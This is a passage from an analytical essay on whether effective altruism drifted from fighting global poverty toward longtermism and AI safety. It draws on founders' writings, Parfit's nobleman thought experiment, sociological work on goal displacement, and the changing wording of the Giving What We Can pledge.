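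Some of the most damaging quotations are complaints by members. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan urged effective altruists to name the cause they really thought best, and complained that people who gave only to MIRI were writing introductory articles full of poverty examples. The same year, an anonymous former employee of an effective altruist organisation reported that colleagues joked about using poverty to get people in the door. These insider accounts are good evidence that the practice existed, but the objections also suggest that members had never agreed on it.

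### Whether there was a plan from the start

If the founders planned the deception from day one, there should have been a day one and a group of founders to do the planning. Jeff Kaufman, an early member, finds neither in *When Did EA Start?* (2023). By Kaufman's account there was no movement at the beginning of 2008 and there was one by 2012, but it "coalesced out of a lot of different strands". These included:

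- a 2003 paper by Bostrom on the enormous number of future lives at stake in space settlement;
- GiveWell's first blog posts, from December 2006;
- discussions of charity on Felicifia during 2009;
- the first 30 members of Giving What We Can, who joined in November 2009;
- a contest on LessWrong in December 2010 for the best essay explaining the idea.

Kaufman hesitates to count Giving What We Can fully as a start of the movement, because it then focused only on global poverty. He also points out that MIRI dates from about 2000 and later grew into effective altruism. *History of effective altruism* likewise describes GiveWell separately from the LessWrong community, which already worried about AI and came to share many members with the movement.

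Kaufman is a sympathetic insider, but most of the events he relies on left dated records that others can check. This evidence counts against both groups of critics. Effective altruists were concerned about existential risk from the beginning, so they cannot have picked up that concern only when technology billionaires arrived. But concern about poverty had independent origins, and GiveWell's founders did not set out to recruit for Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In 2011 Giving What We Can's pledge still committed members to fighting poverty in developing countries, and anyone secretly raising money for AI research is unlikely to have chosen that wording.

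The leading organisations' outreach to the general public between 2013 and 2016 looks more like a bait and switch. Most of the material was about poverty, and Gleiberman finds that some of the people who joined felt tricked when others later encouraged them to work on AI. In 2019 EA Hub, a resource site for local groups, published conversation tips that included a passage on preventing "bait and switch". It acknowledged that many leaders cared more about the long-term future than about poverty or animals. It said poverty was easier to talk about, but a newcomer who heard only about poverty might feel misled on arriving at an event about speculative research. It therefore advised organisers to mention a wide range of causes, even if they spent more time on one.

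The passage advises telling newcomers about the other causes early. Weiss-Blatt reads this as advice on avoiding the appearance of a bait and switch, but following it would also reduce the deception itself. The passage confirms that organisers knew people could feel deceived, and it came too late to help anyone who had joined in 2015. Even Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker who would otherwise give up almost everything except longtermist work, thinks the movement made "implicit promises" to outsiders.

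The Centre for Effective Altruism had by then changed its approach to recruitment. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked there, argued that mass media oversimplified the movement's ideas and left people thinking that effective altruism was all about earning money and donating it to GiveWell's charities. Vaughan preferred to reach fewer people by talking to them in person. Leaders who wanted as many deceived recruits as possible would have had little reason to correct this impression. But the correction also supports Gleiberman's argument, because it shows that someone at the Centre thought a common public understanding of effective altruism was mistaken.

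New members experienced the change differently. One who had joined because of GiveWell's top charities wrote on the EA Forum in 2022 that accepting longtermism had taken several years, but that "I never felt duped or bait-and-switched". This member saw cause neutrality as an important part of effective altruism that naturally led to stranger ideas. Hilton and the people who complained to Hilton felt manipulated by much the same process. Whether a newcomer was persuaded or manipulated depends partly on whether the person persuading them would have accepted "malaria nets" as an answer, and this is seldom clear from forum posts.

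### Why the two charges conflict

Critics sometimes accuse effective altruists both of abandoning the poor and of never having cared about them. The same people cannot be guilty of both, because nobody can abandon an aim they never had. If poverty was only a front, the leaders' early appeals for malaria nets were dishonest, and it makes no sense to ask them to return to their original ideals. If the leaders cared most about poverty and later changed their minds, those appeals were honest. Evidence such as a 2011 post favouring work on existential risk therefore supports the charge of a false front but weakens the charge of drift.

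Both charges can be partly true of different people. Some leaders ranked existential risk above poverty by 2012, while most people who took the pledge probably did not. As those leaders gained influence over funding, career advice and introductory materials, they could have shifted the movement's priorities towards theirs without changing their own aims.

Gleiberman avoids this conclusion by identifying the movement with the people who founded, led and funded it. Gleiberman calls those who joined to fight poverty "grassroots effective altruists" and places them only half inside the movement. This definition almost rules out drift, because ordinary members' views hardly count towards what the movement was for. But without those members, the movement would have had few pledges or university groups. The early pledger who wrote *The sad decline of effective altruism* helped to run one of those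 groups and saw the movement change, whatever its founders had privately believed.

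## The case that the commitment was always to a question

Defenders say that effective altruists set out to discover how to do the most good, and that global poverty was their first answer. On this view, people who change their answer after learning more are still faithful to the question. Some critics say that effective altruists abandoned the poor, and others that they never cared, but defenders reject the assumption behind both charges, that the movement's professed aim was to fight poverty. Many defenders also argue that nobody abandoned the poor, because the movement kept funding global health, and on a larger scale, as it took up other causes.

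Both the charge and the defence are more than ten years old. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews left a conference of effective altruists worried, and wrote in Vox that the movement had mostly been about fighting global poverty "in the beginning" but was turning into a way to fund computer science research to prevent an AI apocalypse. Several members replied in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the movement had "always been about challenging received wisdom". Karnofsky (2014), in *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, had already called it "a popular idea" among effective altruists that most of the people they can help do not exist yet.

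### Toner's question

The defence takes its slogan from Helen Toner's 2014 forum post *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. Toner argued that most movements answer a question. Feminists say that men and women should be equal, and secularists say that the church should have no role in government. Effective altruists instead ask how they can do the most good with what they have. Toner called the causes they support "best guesses, not core ideas", and said they must change their priorities as soon as they learn of something better.

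Toner concluded that members should avoid calling themselves "effective altruists", because outsiders hear a boast that their altruism works. In her view, members should also ask newcomers about the causes that matter to them, and can honestly say they want to be persuaded.

A commenter objected that the question comes with a method, which is to count everyone roughly equally, compare all the options with an open mind, doubt one's own conclusions and use evidence to persuade others. Toner agreed, and said the post was not meant as a formal definition. Toner could also imagine one day disagreeing with the people who identify with the movement, but not giving up the question. The slogan therefore does not guarantee that the movement will stay faithful to the question, and Toner would have to stick with the question and oppose the movement's members if they stopped asking it honestly.

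### MacAskill's definition

Seventeen people chose the name "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011, but they did not agree on an official definition. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, proposed one with two parts:

1. People use evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources. They tentatively take "good" to mean well-being, and count everyone's well-being equally.
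2. They use what they find to try to improve the world.

MacAskill compared defining effective altruism to engineering. He wanted a concept that matched what effective altruists did and what their leaders meant, and that was useful to the public. It had to be broad enough for people with many moral views but definite enough to change what they do, which he called "a tricky balancing act".

The definition describes a project but sets no duty to join it and no amount to give. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80% opposed including any duty to make sacrifices, and 12.5% wanted one. MacAskill therefore left out the duty to give that Singer had defended in 1972.

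He did set some limits. The definition excludes people who think their compatriots' well-being matters more than foreigners', and people who value art or biodiversity for its own sake. Utilitarians, egalitarians and people who give priority to the worst-off all fit within it.

Cause neutrality follows from the first part of the definition. If everyone counts equally and the aim is to do the most good, members should switch causes when they could do more good that way without violating anyone's rights. MacAskill therefore listed the idea that effective altruism is "just about fighting poverty" as a common misconception. He blamed journalists and academic critics for writing almost entirely about the movement's work on poverty, although he acknowledged that poverty was its members' most common top priority.

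Critics can fairly object that by 2019 the longtermist turn was well under way, and that MacAskill deliberately fitted his definition to the leaders' current views. If those views had drifted, the definition would reflect the change. Karnofsky's explanation from 2013 is better evidence because it is earlier. He described effective altruism as getting the most good out of every dollar and every hour, and named no cause.

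### The case for cause neutrality

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell defends cause neutrality by asking who loses when donors are loyal to a particular group. In 2016 the head of Oxfam GB, Mark Goldring, worried that effective altruist thinking would lead his charity to abandon children in South Sudan, where schooling is expensive, for children in Bangladesh, where it is cheaper. Chappell replied with a hypothetical example in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). If Oxfam could afford to educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh, choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling. A charity with a limited budget always leaves some people without help, so Chappell thinks it should leave out as few as possible.

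The same reasoning answers the charge that effective altruists abandoned the poor. If a donor could save more people by preventing a pandemic than by buying malaria nets, a donor who kept buying nets would be abandoning the larger group. But Chappell's example compares school places, which can be counted, and nobody can count the people saved by an AI safety grant in the same way.

Goldring could also answer that the children in South Sudan need help more. MacAskill's definition allows for this, since it includes people who give priority to the worst-off. A member with that view could keep funding the global poor, even if other causes would produce more total well-being, and still be taking part in the project. Cause neutrality allows members to conclude that the poor should come first, as long as they don't assume it from the start.

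### The claim that nobody abandoned the poor

The second argument is about what the movement has done, regardless of what its members originally promised. Piper (2022) made it in *Caring about the future doesn't mean ignoring the present*, published in Vox the same month as MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. By GiveWell's estimate, effective altruists had just given more to present-day global health and development than in any earlier year. Piper concluded that the causes did not have to compete for a fixed sum, because most Americans give little to charity and a growing movement could bring in new donors for both malaria and AI.

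Piper conceded that nobody could rule out even faster growth without longtermism. In the EA Forum's discussion of Piper's article, a commenter who worked full-time on reducing existential risk pressed this point. Funding for global health can grow while longtermism takes money and people from it, so the right comparison is with what the poor would have received if effective altruists had never taken up the long-term future. The commenter believed that longtermism was doing the poor "obvious and immediate harm", and that the question was whether the benefits outweighed it.

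Defenders returned to this argument in 2026. *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (Olvera, 2026) lists work that gets little press coverage. The movement's donors paid for the final trial of a cheap malaria vaccine, helped remove lead from paint, and supported bans on the pesticides that people in poor farming countries most often use to kill themselves. Olvera also included campaigns to build more housing in the United States and lamps that kill airborne germs, so the list shows the range of the movement's causes as much as its commitment to the poor. Robinson made a similar point about global health funding in the interview that eNCA carried.

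### How the two arguments pull apart

Defenders often use both arguments together, as Singer does in the reply that Jamil posted. But neither argument depends on the other.

If effective altruists examined the evidence honestly, decided that AI safety did far more good than anything else, and stopped funding malaria nets altogether, they would fully meet Toner's standard of faithfulness. They would fail Piper's standard, since Piper wrote that if effective altruists stopped helping people alive today, it would be hard to be sure the movement was good overall.

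Suppose effective altruists doubled their spending on malaria nets every year because nets were popular with the public, while privately believing the money would do more good elsewhere. Nobody could say they had abandoned the poor, but they would have stopped acting on their own answer to the question of how to do the most good.

A defender who uses both arguments therefore has to explain why a cause-neutral movement still funds global health. If its members thought that AI safety did much more good per dollar, each grant for malaria would look like a mistake. One good explanation is that the best AI projects may be unable to use more money effectively. Another is that members disagree about which cause is best. A funder who is unsure may also practise worldview diversification, which means dividing a budget between several moral and empirical outlooks. But these are reasons to keep funding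 the poor for now, and they could disappear, so under the first argument poor families have no assurance that anyone will fund their bed nets next year.

### Whether an open question promises anything

In *The Effective Altruism Shell Game 2.0*, the writer Freddie deBoer criticizes the movement's stated aim as too broad. Everyone who sincerely gives to charity wants to do it well, he argues, so "who could argue with that?" He thinks effective altruism, defined so broadly, is no more a philosophy than "do politics good" is a political platform. People who ask for specifics, he says, find a fixation on AI and debates about whether termites are sentient. He calls this a shell game because he thinks the only parts of effective altruism worth praising are not particular to it.

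This objection threatens the first argument because a commitment that allows every possible change cannot be used to show that any particular change was faithful to it. If a cancer charity began to fund opera, its directors could say that they had always been committed to doing good, but their donors would still feel cheated.

Chappell replies that the principles would be truisms "if they weren't so widely neglected". In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Scott Alexander (2023) roughly defines an effective altruist as someone who gives a fixed percentage of income, traditionally 10%, or takes a job in a charitable field, thinks as hard about where to give as an investor thinks about stocks, and acts on the result. He guesses that fewer than a tenth of people do the first, and that fewer than a tenth of those do the second. He compares the movement to Alcoholics Anonymous, since many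 drinkers want to quit but only some join a group that helps them do it.

Alexander's definition has content, but much of it comes from the demand to give or to change jobs, which most of the movement's leaders had wanted to keep out of the official definition. In *Effective Altruism As A Tower Of Assumptions* (2022), he puts the drowning child at the core and calls the rest "just commentary". He argues that people who reject AI safety should move down to the next floor of the tower and give a tenth of their income to the global poor. This is a good answer to critics who give nothing, but not to the early pledger who wrote *The sad decline of effective altruism*, who had already been giving this way for years and complained that the movement had moved away from it.

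MacAskill's definition also has content, because some people reject it. The political adviser who objected to putting "foreigners over citizens" denies that everyone counts equally, and Crary denies that anyone can rank actions by how much good they do. Benjamin Todd, one of the seventeen people who chose the movement's name, turned the definition into a claim that these critics could dispute. *Clarifying the core of effective altruism* quotes him as saying that anyone who wants to contribute to the common good makes "a mistake" by not pursuing the project.

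DeBoer is therefore wrong that nobody could argue with the aim, but a narrower version of his objection holds, because the definition excludes some motives and values but no cause that might improve lives. Even the focus on well-being is provisional, since MacAskill would revise the definition if members came to believe that other goods mattered more. He also regards disputes about how best to promote well-being as "in-house". Chappell similarly tells critics who want to change the political system that if their evidence is good, effective altruists should already agree with them. On this view, proof that AI safety grants were useless would show that effective altruists had made a mistake, but not that they had betrayed their commitment.

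People can still betray the project in other ways. Timmerman (2019) points out in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem* that someone who takes on a project ought to do what it requires, even if they had no duty to take it on. A vegan, for example, ought to avoid animal products. By the same reasoning, effective altruists fail at their project if they choose AI safety because their friends work on it, or ignore evidence that it does little good. So does a donor who keeps buying bed nets out of habit after concluding that another charity would save more lives.

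Timmerman's main complaint is that "do the most good" can imply two different actions even when everyone agrees on the facts. In his example, Sally has $500. If she buys a concert ticket today, the profits will save two lives. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she could give it to a charity that would save three, but she knows that she would buy the ticket then instead and save nobody. Timmerman would judge her by the most good she could do, but advise her to act on the most she actually will do. The problem comes from people's future failings, so it does not support deBoer's complaint about breadth, but it does show that the question is less clear than its defenders suggest.

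The first argument also depends on how widely effective altruists looked for answers, and some members have doubted that the search was ever very open. The usual reasons for working on AI safety are that many experts take the danger seriously, the stakes are enormous and few people work on it. Someone could make a similar case for designing an alternative to global capitalism, or for finding out which religion, if any, is true, yet effective altruists have hardly investigated either. MacAskill's examples partly answer this doubt. By 2019, people in the movement had supported freer migration, new voting systems and criminal justice reform, none of which follows obviously from a concern with malaria or AI. The search was wider than critics often describe, but these examples do not show that anyone judged all the causes by the same standard.

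### Splitting or renaming the movement

Effective altruists could use two names if one misleads people. In 2022 some members proposed that work on existential risk become a separate movement. They argued that people who fear dying in a pandemic can support better defences without reading Singer or caring about trillions of future lives. Meanwhile, donors who liked evidence-based charity were losing interest when they found so much talk about the far future. DeBoer, in a comment under his own essay, went further and urged people to "break up with" effective altruism and promote efficiency within existing charities.

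Opponents of splitting replied that many people who now work on existential risk first came for another cause and changed their minds, and that closing that route would lose future recruits. Gleiberman calls the same route indoctrination, and so would count closing it as a benefit.

A better argument against splitting is that people need somewhere to compare causes if they are to stay neutral between them. Members of a movement devoted to AI would have little reason to leave if AI turned out to be safe, and members of a poverty movement would have little reason to consider AI. MacAskill made a similar point when he said he would rather promote goals than means. Someone who cares about the long-term future can move to the next problem when circumstances change, whereas someone recruited only through fear of AI may stop altogether.

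Alexander would prefer to call the philosophy "Systematic Altruism" and give a different name to the network of people who pursue it together. Bill Gates, for instance, follows the philosophy but does not belong to the network. But Alexander thinks the movement cannot rebrand itself now, and that people who share staff, funders and conferences need some name for what they have in common.

Part of the split is happening without anyone having decided on it. Olvera reports that AI safety now has its own training and recruitment programmes, that many people join because they worry about AI and not because of effective altruism, and that the field is in practice "becoming a separate movement". Those recruits never promised anything to the global poor, so nobody can accuse them personally of drifting. But Coefficient Giving still funds both AI safety and global health, and the two would compete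 for its money even as separate movements.

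## What counts as value drift in a movement

Critics and defenders disagree about value drift partly because they mean different things by it. The entry *Value drift* on the movement's online forum defines it as change in the values of an individual or a community. Such drift can be welcome, since people sometimes grow wiser, but some would be dismayed to learn that their future self had moved to the opposite end of the political spectrum.

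An accusation of drift depends on the narrower meaning, a change over time in a person's or group's aims rather than in their beliefs about how to achieve them. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug because a trial found it useless has changed her mind about how to help her patients, but her aim has changed if she stops because she no longer cares about them.

### The Russian nobleman

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young Russian in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals,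 she should think of the man who asks as only his later self. In middle age he does lose them and asks for her consent to revoke the document.

Parfit thought the wife might reasonably refuse, because giving in would betray the young man she had married. He contrasted the case with that of a smoker who asks a friend never to hand over a cigarette, even if the smoker begs for one. The friend can ignore the begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The landowner, however, may be thinking as clearly as ever and no longer want what he used to want.

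The landowner is a clear case of value drift because he has learned nothing new about the land or the peasants. If he had instead discovered huge debts on the estates, which the peasants would have to pay, his younger, socialist self would also have wanted to revoke the document, and his wife could have agreed without betraying anyone. The family keeps the land in both cases, so a neighbour who looked only at the title deeds could not tell whether his ideals had changed.

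Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, raised three difficulties with the story. Parfit also held that people cannot bind their later selves by a promise, so it is unclear what right the young man had to give away an older man's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed too over twenty years or so, so her own promise may have weakened. And a man who loses his socialism keeps many of his memories, traits and projects, which leaves him some standing to release her from her promise.

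Beck's objections apply to movements too. Showing that a movement's aim has changed does not show that its present members did anything wrong, since the people who founded it in their twenties had no obvious right to decide what strangers would care about fifteen years later. An organisation that took donations for one purpose and spent them on another would have done wrong because it broke a promise. That is separate from changing its aims, since a charity can do either without the other.

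### Members who stop giving

Effective altruists have long worried about the nobleman's problem in their own lives. *Why It's Important to Know the Risk of Value Drift*, a post on the movement's forum, describes value drift as becoming less motivated to do altruistic things. Its author followed acquaintances in the movement for five years to see how many reduced their commitment. People who had only switched causes, for example from AI safety to malaria nets, were deliberately left out of the count.

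On that definition, every member could move from malaria nets to AI safety without any value drift. Critics, however, complain about people who are as committed as ever, but to something else. A critic and a defender can therefore disagree about whether the same person has drifted, and each can be right under their own definition.

The post's advice resembles the nobleman's document. It recommends that members who don't yet know where to give put the money in a donor-advised fund, an account that commits it to charity, so that they cannot later spend it on "a fancier wedding or a bigger house". Timmerman notes that MacAskill counted a related risk, being "corrupted by one's colleagues", among the disadvantages of taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Parfit used the same word in his 1984 retelling of the Russian story, in which the young man calls the future landowner his "corrupted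 later self".

A commenter on the post objected that people who do less have not necessarily changed their values. Someone who moves to a city with few other members may care as much as before but find it harder to act. She had recently had a baby, and was hurt that others in the movement assumed she had lost interest in doing good, when nobody assumed the same of the baby's father.

Behaviour can also make a change of values look like a change of mind. A comment on another forum post, *The EA movement's values are drifting*, illustrates this with two imaginary billionaires, April and Autumn, who both begin by funding malaria nets. Both think research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) has a 0.01% chance of success, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The expected benefit is one million lives (0.0001 × 10 billion), which is less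 than they expect from the nets.

Later both switch to alignment research, which they now expect to save the equivalent of one billion lives. April has changed only her estimate of the odds. She still values success at 10 billion lives but now puts its chance at 10%. Autumn still puts the chance at 0.01%, but her moral view has changed, and she now thinks success would be as good as saving 10 trillion lives, perhaps because she has begun to count future generations. They make identical grants, so nobody could tell from these which of them had changed her values.

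Autumn might even deny that she had drifted. She has taken up a new aim if she originally meant to help the people who are poor today, but if she always meant to help everyone whose life counts, she has only come to believe that more lives count. Which is true depends on how broadly she originally understood her aim, and she may never have thought about that.

The post is about people who leave the movement. Its author had once interviewed members about value drift, and was puzzled when a couple of them said they might leave if the movement's values drifted. After six years of change, the author found that answer less odd. The changes listed were the dominance of longtermism, a greater willingness to take risks, more money for long shots, and spending on luxuries for members. The author concluded that some people may leave to keep their values.

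A commenter replied that all of these seemed more like strategies than values, unlike core values such as seeking the truth and having the greatest possible impact. But the commenter could imagine members who no longer reason from those core values to longtermism and simply start from it. Longtermism would then have changed from a strategy into an aim without anyone deciding that it should.

### What is different about a group

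Parfit compared the survival of a person to that of a nation, which survives as long as enough of its people and political system carry on. Some of these continuities had weakened after the Norman Conquest. Parfit thought that once historians know which ones, they have no further fact to discover about whether the old nation had ceased to exist. Philosophers disagree about whether this is true of persons, but it is surely true of movements. People can find out which of effective altruism's members, organisations, methods and aims have carried over since 2011, and why the others have not, but they have no further fact to discover about whether it is "really" the same movement.

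The landowner's ideals could fade only if he changed. A movement's priorities can change in several ways, some of which require no change in any individual:

- Members learn something and revise their views.
- Different people join, or the people who leave are not typical of those who stay.
- Donors change, or the same donors decide to pay for different work.
- Leaders acquire an interest in a different goal and steer the movement towards it.

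Defenders who say that "the movement followed the arguments" describe a group as if it were one person changing their mind. That description fits only if the people who once favoured work on global poverty are the ones who now favour work on AI.

### One hundred people

Suppose a movement has 100 people, of whom 80 put global poverty first and 20 put AI safety first. Ten years later it again has 100 people, but only 40 of them put poverty first. This could have happened in at least three ways.

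In one, nobody joins or leaves. Forty of the 80 people who favoured poverty read the arguments about AI and change their minds.

In another case, nobody changes their mind. Half of each camp leaves for ordinary reasons, such as a new job or a new baby, so 40 people who prioritise reducing poverty and 10 who prioritise AI remain. The 50 people who replace those who left all heard of the movement through its work on AI and put AI first.

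In the last case, one donor pays the salaries of 50 members, and the other 50 are volunteers. In each half, 40 people initially favour work on poverty and 10 favour work on AI. The donor then decides to pay only for AI work. The 40 employees who favour work on poverty lose their jobs and leave, and the donor's organisations replace them with 40 people who favour work on AI. The volunteers all stay and keep their views.

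| | Persuasion | Turnover | Donor's hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who put poverty first at the end | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| People who changed their minds | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Original members who remain | 100 | 50 | 60 |
| Share of those original members who put poverty first | 40% | 80% | 67% |
| Newcomers | 0 | 50 | 40 |

The total is the same in all three histories. The number who favour poverty at the end equals 80, minus those persuaded to switch, minus those who left, plus any newcomers who favour poverty. Persuasion gives 80 − 40 − 0 + 0 = 40, while turnover and the donor's hiring both give 80 − 0 − 40 + 0 = 40. To tell turnover from the donor's hiring, even a researcher who knew each of these numbers would also need to know who held the paid jobs and who had chosen them. Among the volunteers in the last history, 80% still put poverty first.

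Real movements combine all three, and the categories can be hard to tell apart. If the donor's employees had tried to keep their jobs by saying they now favoured AI, a survey would have wrongly recorded 40 cases of persuasion.

These histories also have different implications for drift. If the 40 people who were persuaded resemble April, the movement has kept its aim and changed its view of how best to achieve it. If they resemble Autumn, its aim may have changed. In the turnover history no individual has drifted, but the movement may have, depending on what the newcomers want. They share the founders' aim if they want to do the most good and think AI safety is the best way to do it, but not if they mainly want to survive the next twenty years. Even if they share it, nobody in the movement has changed their mind, so its members cannot offer the new priorities as proof that they follow the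 evidence.

The donor's hiring is the hardest case to classify. The donor may have studied the question carefully and been right, but even then the change reflects one person's reasoning, and the other members might have rejected it if asked.

### How organisations change their goals

Sociologists have studied such changes for more than a century. Robert Michels gave the most pessimistic account in a 1911 book on socialist parties and trade unions, from which *Oligarchy* reprints long extracts. These organisations began with almost complete equality. Some early English unions chose their delegates by lot or in rotation, and the local representative of the early German socialists kept his ordinary job. As the work grew more complicated, the organisations needed people who knew the law, could speak in public and had the time, so they began to pay professionals. Ordinary members could no longer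 check the professionals' work and had to rely on summary reports.

The German socialists opened a school in Berlin to train officials. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement and 49 found jobs in it as soon as they finished. The other 40 had to go back to manual labour, and Michels observed that students who failed to get a post tended to become discontented with the party. Nobody had set out to create an elite. Michels, who summed up the result as "Who says organization, says oligarchy," thought one formed mainly because large organisations cannot do without expert leaders.

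A change in who holds power, which was Michels's subject, can lead to a change of aim. Sociologists call it goal displacement when an organisation's original aim is replaced by another, often its own survival or growth. David Sills's encyclopedia article *Voluntary Associations* (1968) describes three ways this happens. Leaders pursue whatever keeps them in their posts, like union officials who are reluctant to "go back to the bench". Staff follow procedures so faithfully that the procedures become ends in themselves. Informal groups of colleagues develop norms of their own, such as doing less work than managers want.

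The pressure can also come from outside. Philip Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American government agency set up in the 1930s to develop a poor region. The agency handed parts of its agricultural programme to local organisations. These gained a place in its policy-making and, according to Sills's summary of the study, deflected it from some of its major goals. Selznick called this co-optation. Critics such as Williams, who think effective altruists have grown too close to AI companies, suspect something similar.

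Other researchers doubted that decline is inevitable. Reinhard Bendix argued that a small group can impose its own idea of success only while members disagree about what success means and how to achieve it. This offers effective altruists little reassurance, because they have deliberately left open what does the most good. In *Avoiding bureaucratization and mission drift in associations*, Rothschild, Chen and colleagues reviewed later research and found that many non-profit organisations avoid both bureaucracy and oligarchy, especially local associations that give every member a say. Local effective altruism groups could work this way, but members do not elect the people who run the movement's largest funder.

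Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash developed a broader theory in a 1966 paper, in which movement organisations could decline, grow, split, merge, become more radical or become more democratic, depending on the pressures inside and around them. The paper grew out of an examination answer Ash had written for Zald's seminar. In *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*, a later conversation about the paper, Garner (formerly Ash) and Zald (2012) recall that the seminar had dwelt on the limits of Michels's model. The broader theory matters for effective altruism because the longtermist turn does not look like the usual slide into caution. Leaders who wanted only to protect their organisations could have kept to malaria nets, which almost nobody objects to. The movement's leaders instead took up a cause that many people found bizarre, though it later brought in a great deal of money.

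An organisation can also change its goal because it has achieved the original one. President Franklin D. Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It asked the public to send dimes to the White House and, according to its own history on the March of Dimes website, spent the next 17 years funding research towards a vaccine. Once the Salk vaccine had succeeded, the foundation could have closed. Sills, who studied it at the time, predicted that it would adapt, largely because its volunteers had already made it more than a polio charity. By 1967 it was working on birth defects. It became the March of Dimes in 1979, and VCU Libraries say it still works to improve the health of mothers and children.

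The sociologist Peter Blau called this process the succession of goals. He wrote that an organisation that has reached its objectives needs new ones to give its members incentives and "to justify its existence". That motive is partly self-serving, yet few people would wish that the foundation had dismissed its staff instead of taking up birth defects. As Sills notes, critics of the idea of goal displacement point out that the new goals may be better than the old.

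The Townsend movement adapted less well. It campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression, and when prosperity returned it turned to recreation for the elderly and sold goods to keep itself going. Its membership fell sharply. The Young Men's Christian Association, by contrast, flourished after it moved from evangelism towards sport and social activities and admitted women and non-Protestants. Sills warned that a few case studies cannot establish when an organisation will adapt successfully.

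Neither label fits effective altruism neatly. Effective altruists had not ended poverty when they took up AI, so they cannot say, as the polio charity could, that their original work was done. Even the polio charity changed its aim only if that aim is described as defeating polio rather than protecting children's health. Critics and defenders of effective altruism disagree in the same way about the movement's original aim, with critics saying it was to help the poor and defenders saying it was to do the most good.

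### Four tests

Since the outcome alone cannot show whether a movement has drifted, people have to look at how and why it changed. The cases above suggest four questions:

1. Would the founders have endorsed the change, given the new evidence?
2. Did its supporters argue for it openly?
3. Would they reverse it if the argument failed?
4. Does it happen to benefit the people who decide?

The question about the founders comes from the example of the nobleman. It keeps the original aim fixed and changes only the evidence, which separates the nobleman who discovers debts from the one who loses his ideals. But effective altruism had several founders, who did not all want the same thing. Those still active are also poor witnesses because they have changed along with the movement, just as the middle-aged nobleman would endorse his own change of heart. A movement can also pass this test while disappointing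 most of its members, if its founders privately preferred the new cause all along.

The relevant records are therefore those from before the change: founding documents, early appeals for money, and any statements by the founders about what would make them support a different cause. Giving What We Can's 2014 rewording of its pledge is a good case for the test, because both versions survive.

Openness matters because goal displacement, in which staff slip into serving their own organisation instead of its aims, usually happens without anyone having to defend it. If supporters of a change explain their reasons publicly, opponents can look for mistakes and people who disagree can leave. Even Michels, who had little hope for democracy within parties, thought the labour movement produced some "free spirits" who never stopped asking why, and that this weakened its leaders' hold.

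But leaders can argue openly for something they have already decided to do. Michels described how established party leaders dismissed challengers as incompetent and claimed to understand the situation more deeply. Such claims are hard to check in a technical field. Many donors can follow the results of a malaria trial, but few can judge a proposal for research on how an AI model works internally. An argument made openly on a specialist forum may also never reach people who donate after reading a newspaper. To apply this test, one would compare the dates of the public arguments with those of the first grants and hires, check whether supporters answered their strongest critics, and look at what organisations told newcomers and small donors at the time.

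The test closest to the definition of value drift is whether supporters would reverse the change, since people give up a means when it stops serving their aim. Suppose April and Autumn have been making identical grants to alignment research, and both learn that it has only a 0.01% chance of success. April's estimate falls back to one million lives and she returns to malaria nets, while Autumn's remains at one billion and she keeps funding alignment research.

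Such news may never arrive, because no trial can show that the chance of preventing a catastrophe is 0.01% rather than 10%, in the way that a trial can show that a charity's programme does not work. People may also fail to turn back for reasons unrelated to their aims. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI cannot easily become an expert on malaria, however sincere her commitment to doing the most good. Some people have several reasons for the same choice, so when one argument fails they can honestly rely on another. An outsider may find it hard to distinguish them from people who will accept any argument for that choice.

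Good evidence would include funders saying in advance what would make them stop, and cases where a funder did stop. It would be especially informative if an organisation had ever moved money from AI back to global health because its estimates had changed.

The question of who benefits comes from Michels and from Sills's union officials. When a change brings leaders higher salaries, more influence or more interesting work, they have a reason to favour it whether or not the arguments for it are good, and they may not notice their own bias. Such bias can also affect many people at once, as it would the employees in the 100-person movement who knew what the donor wanted to hear.

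However, the fact that people benefit from a change in their aims is weak evidence of value drift by itself. The polio foundation's staff kept their jobs because it turned to birth defects, but the change was still worthwhile. Union leaders profit from running unions, yet the sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset concluded that even the most dictatorial union protects workers better than no union, provided that neither the state nor the employer controls it. People who run poverty charities also draw salaries, so if being paid were enough to discredit advocates, effective altruism's earlier work on poverty would be discredited too. People can also abandon their aims without benefiting, as the landowner would have if he had lost his ideals and then gambled the estates away.

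People can therefore use this test to decide where to look harder, and the answers to the other three should count for more. Pay records, lists of grants to organisations whose leaders also advise the funder, and rules on conflicts of interest would help show how much the decision-makers stood to gain. Evidence of what they gave up would also help, because someone who left a higher salary or a more respected career to work on AI is less likely to have chosen it for personal advantage.

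## What donors and members were promised

In 2011, members of Giving What We Can promised to fight poverty, and they now promise to improve the lives of others. This is the best-documented change in the movement's stated aims, because the old pledges survive and members argued publicly about the newest one. Jeff Kaufman, whose wife once led the organisation, used the Internet Archive to trace the changes in wording in *GWWC Pledge History* (2023).

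### Three versions of the pledge

In all three versions of the Giving What We Can pledge, members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to whichever organisations can "most effectively" use it for a stated purpose. That purpose became broader with each revision.

| Version | Purpose | What members could fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | "fight poverty in developing countries" | Work that makes people in developing countries less poor |
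| Early 2014 | "help people in developing countries, now and in the years to come" | Also work that saves lives without reducing poverty, work that takes years to pay off, and work on existential risk if the benefit to people in developing countries alone justifies it |
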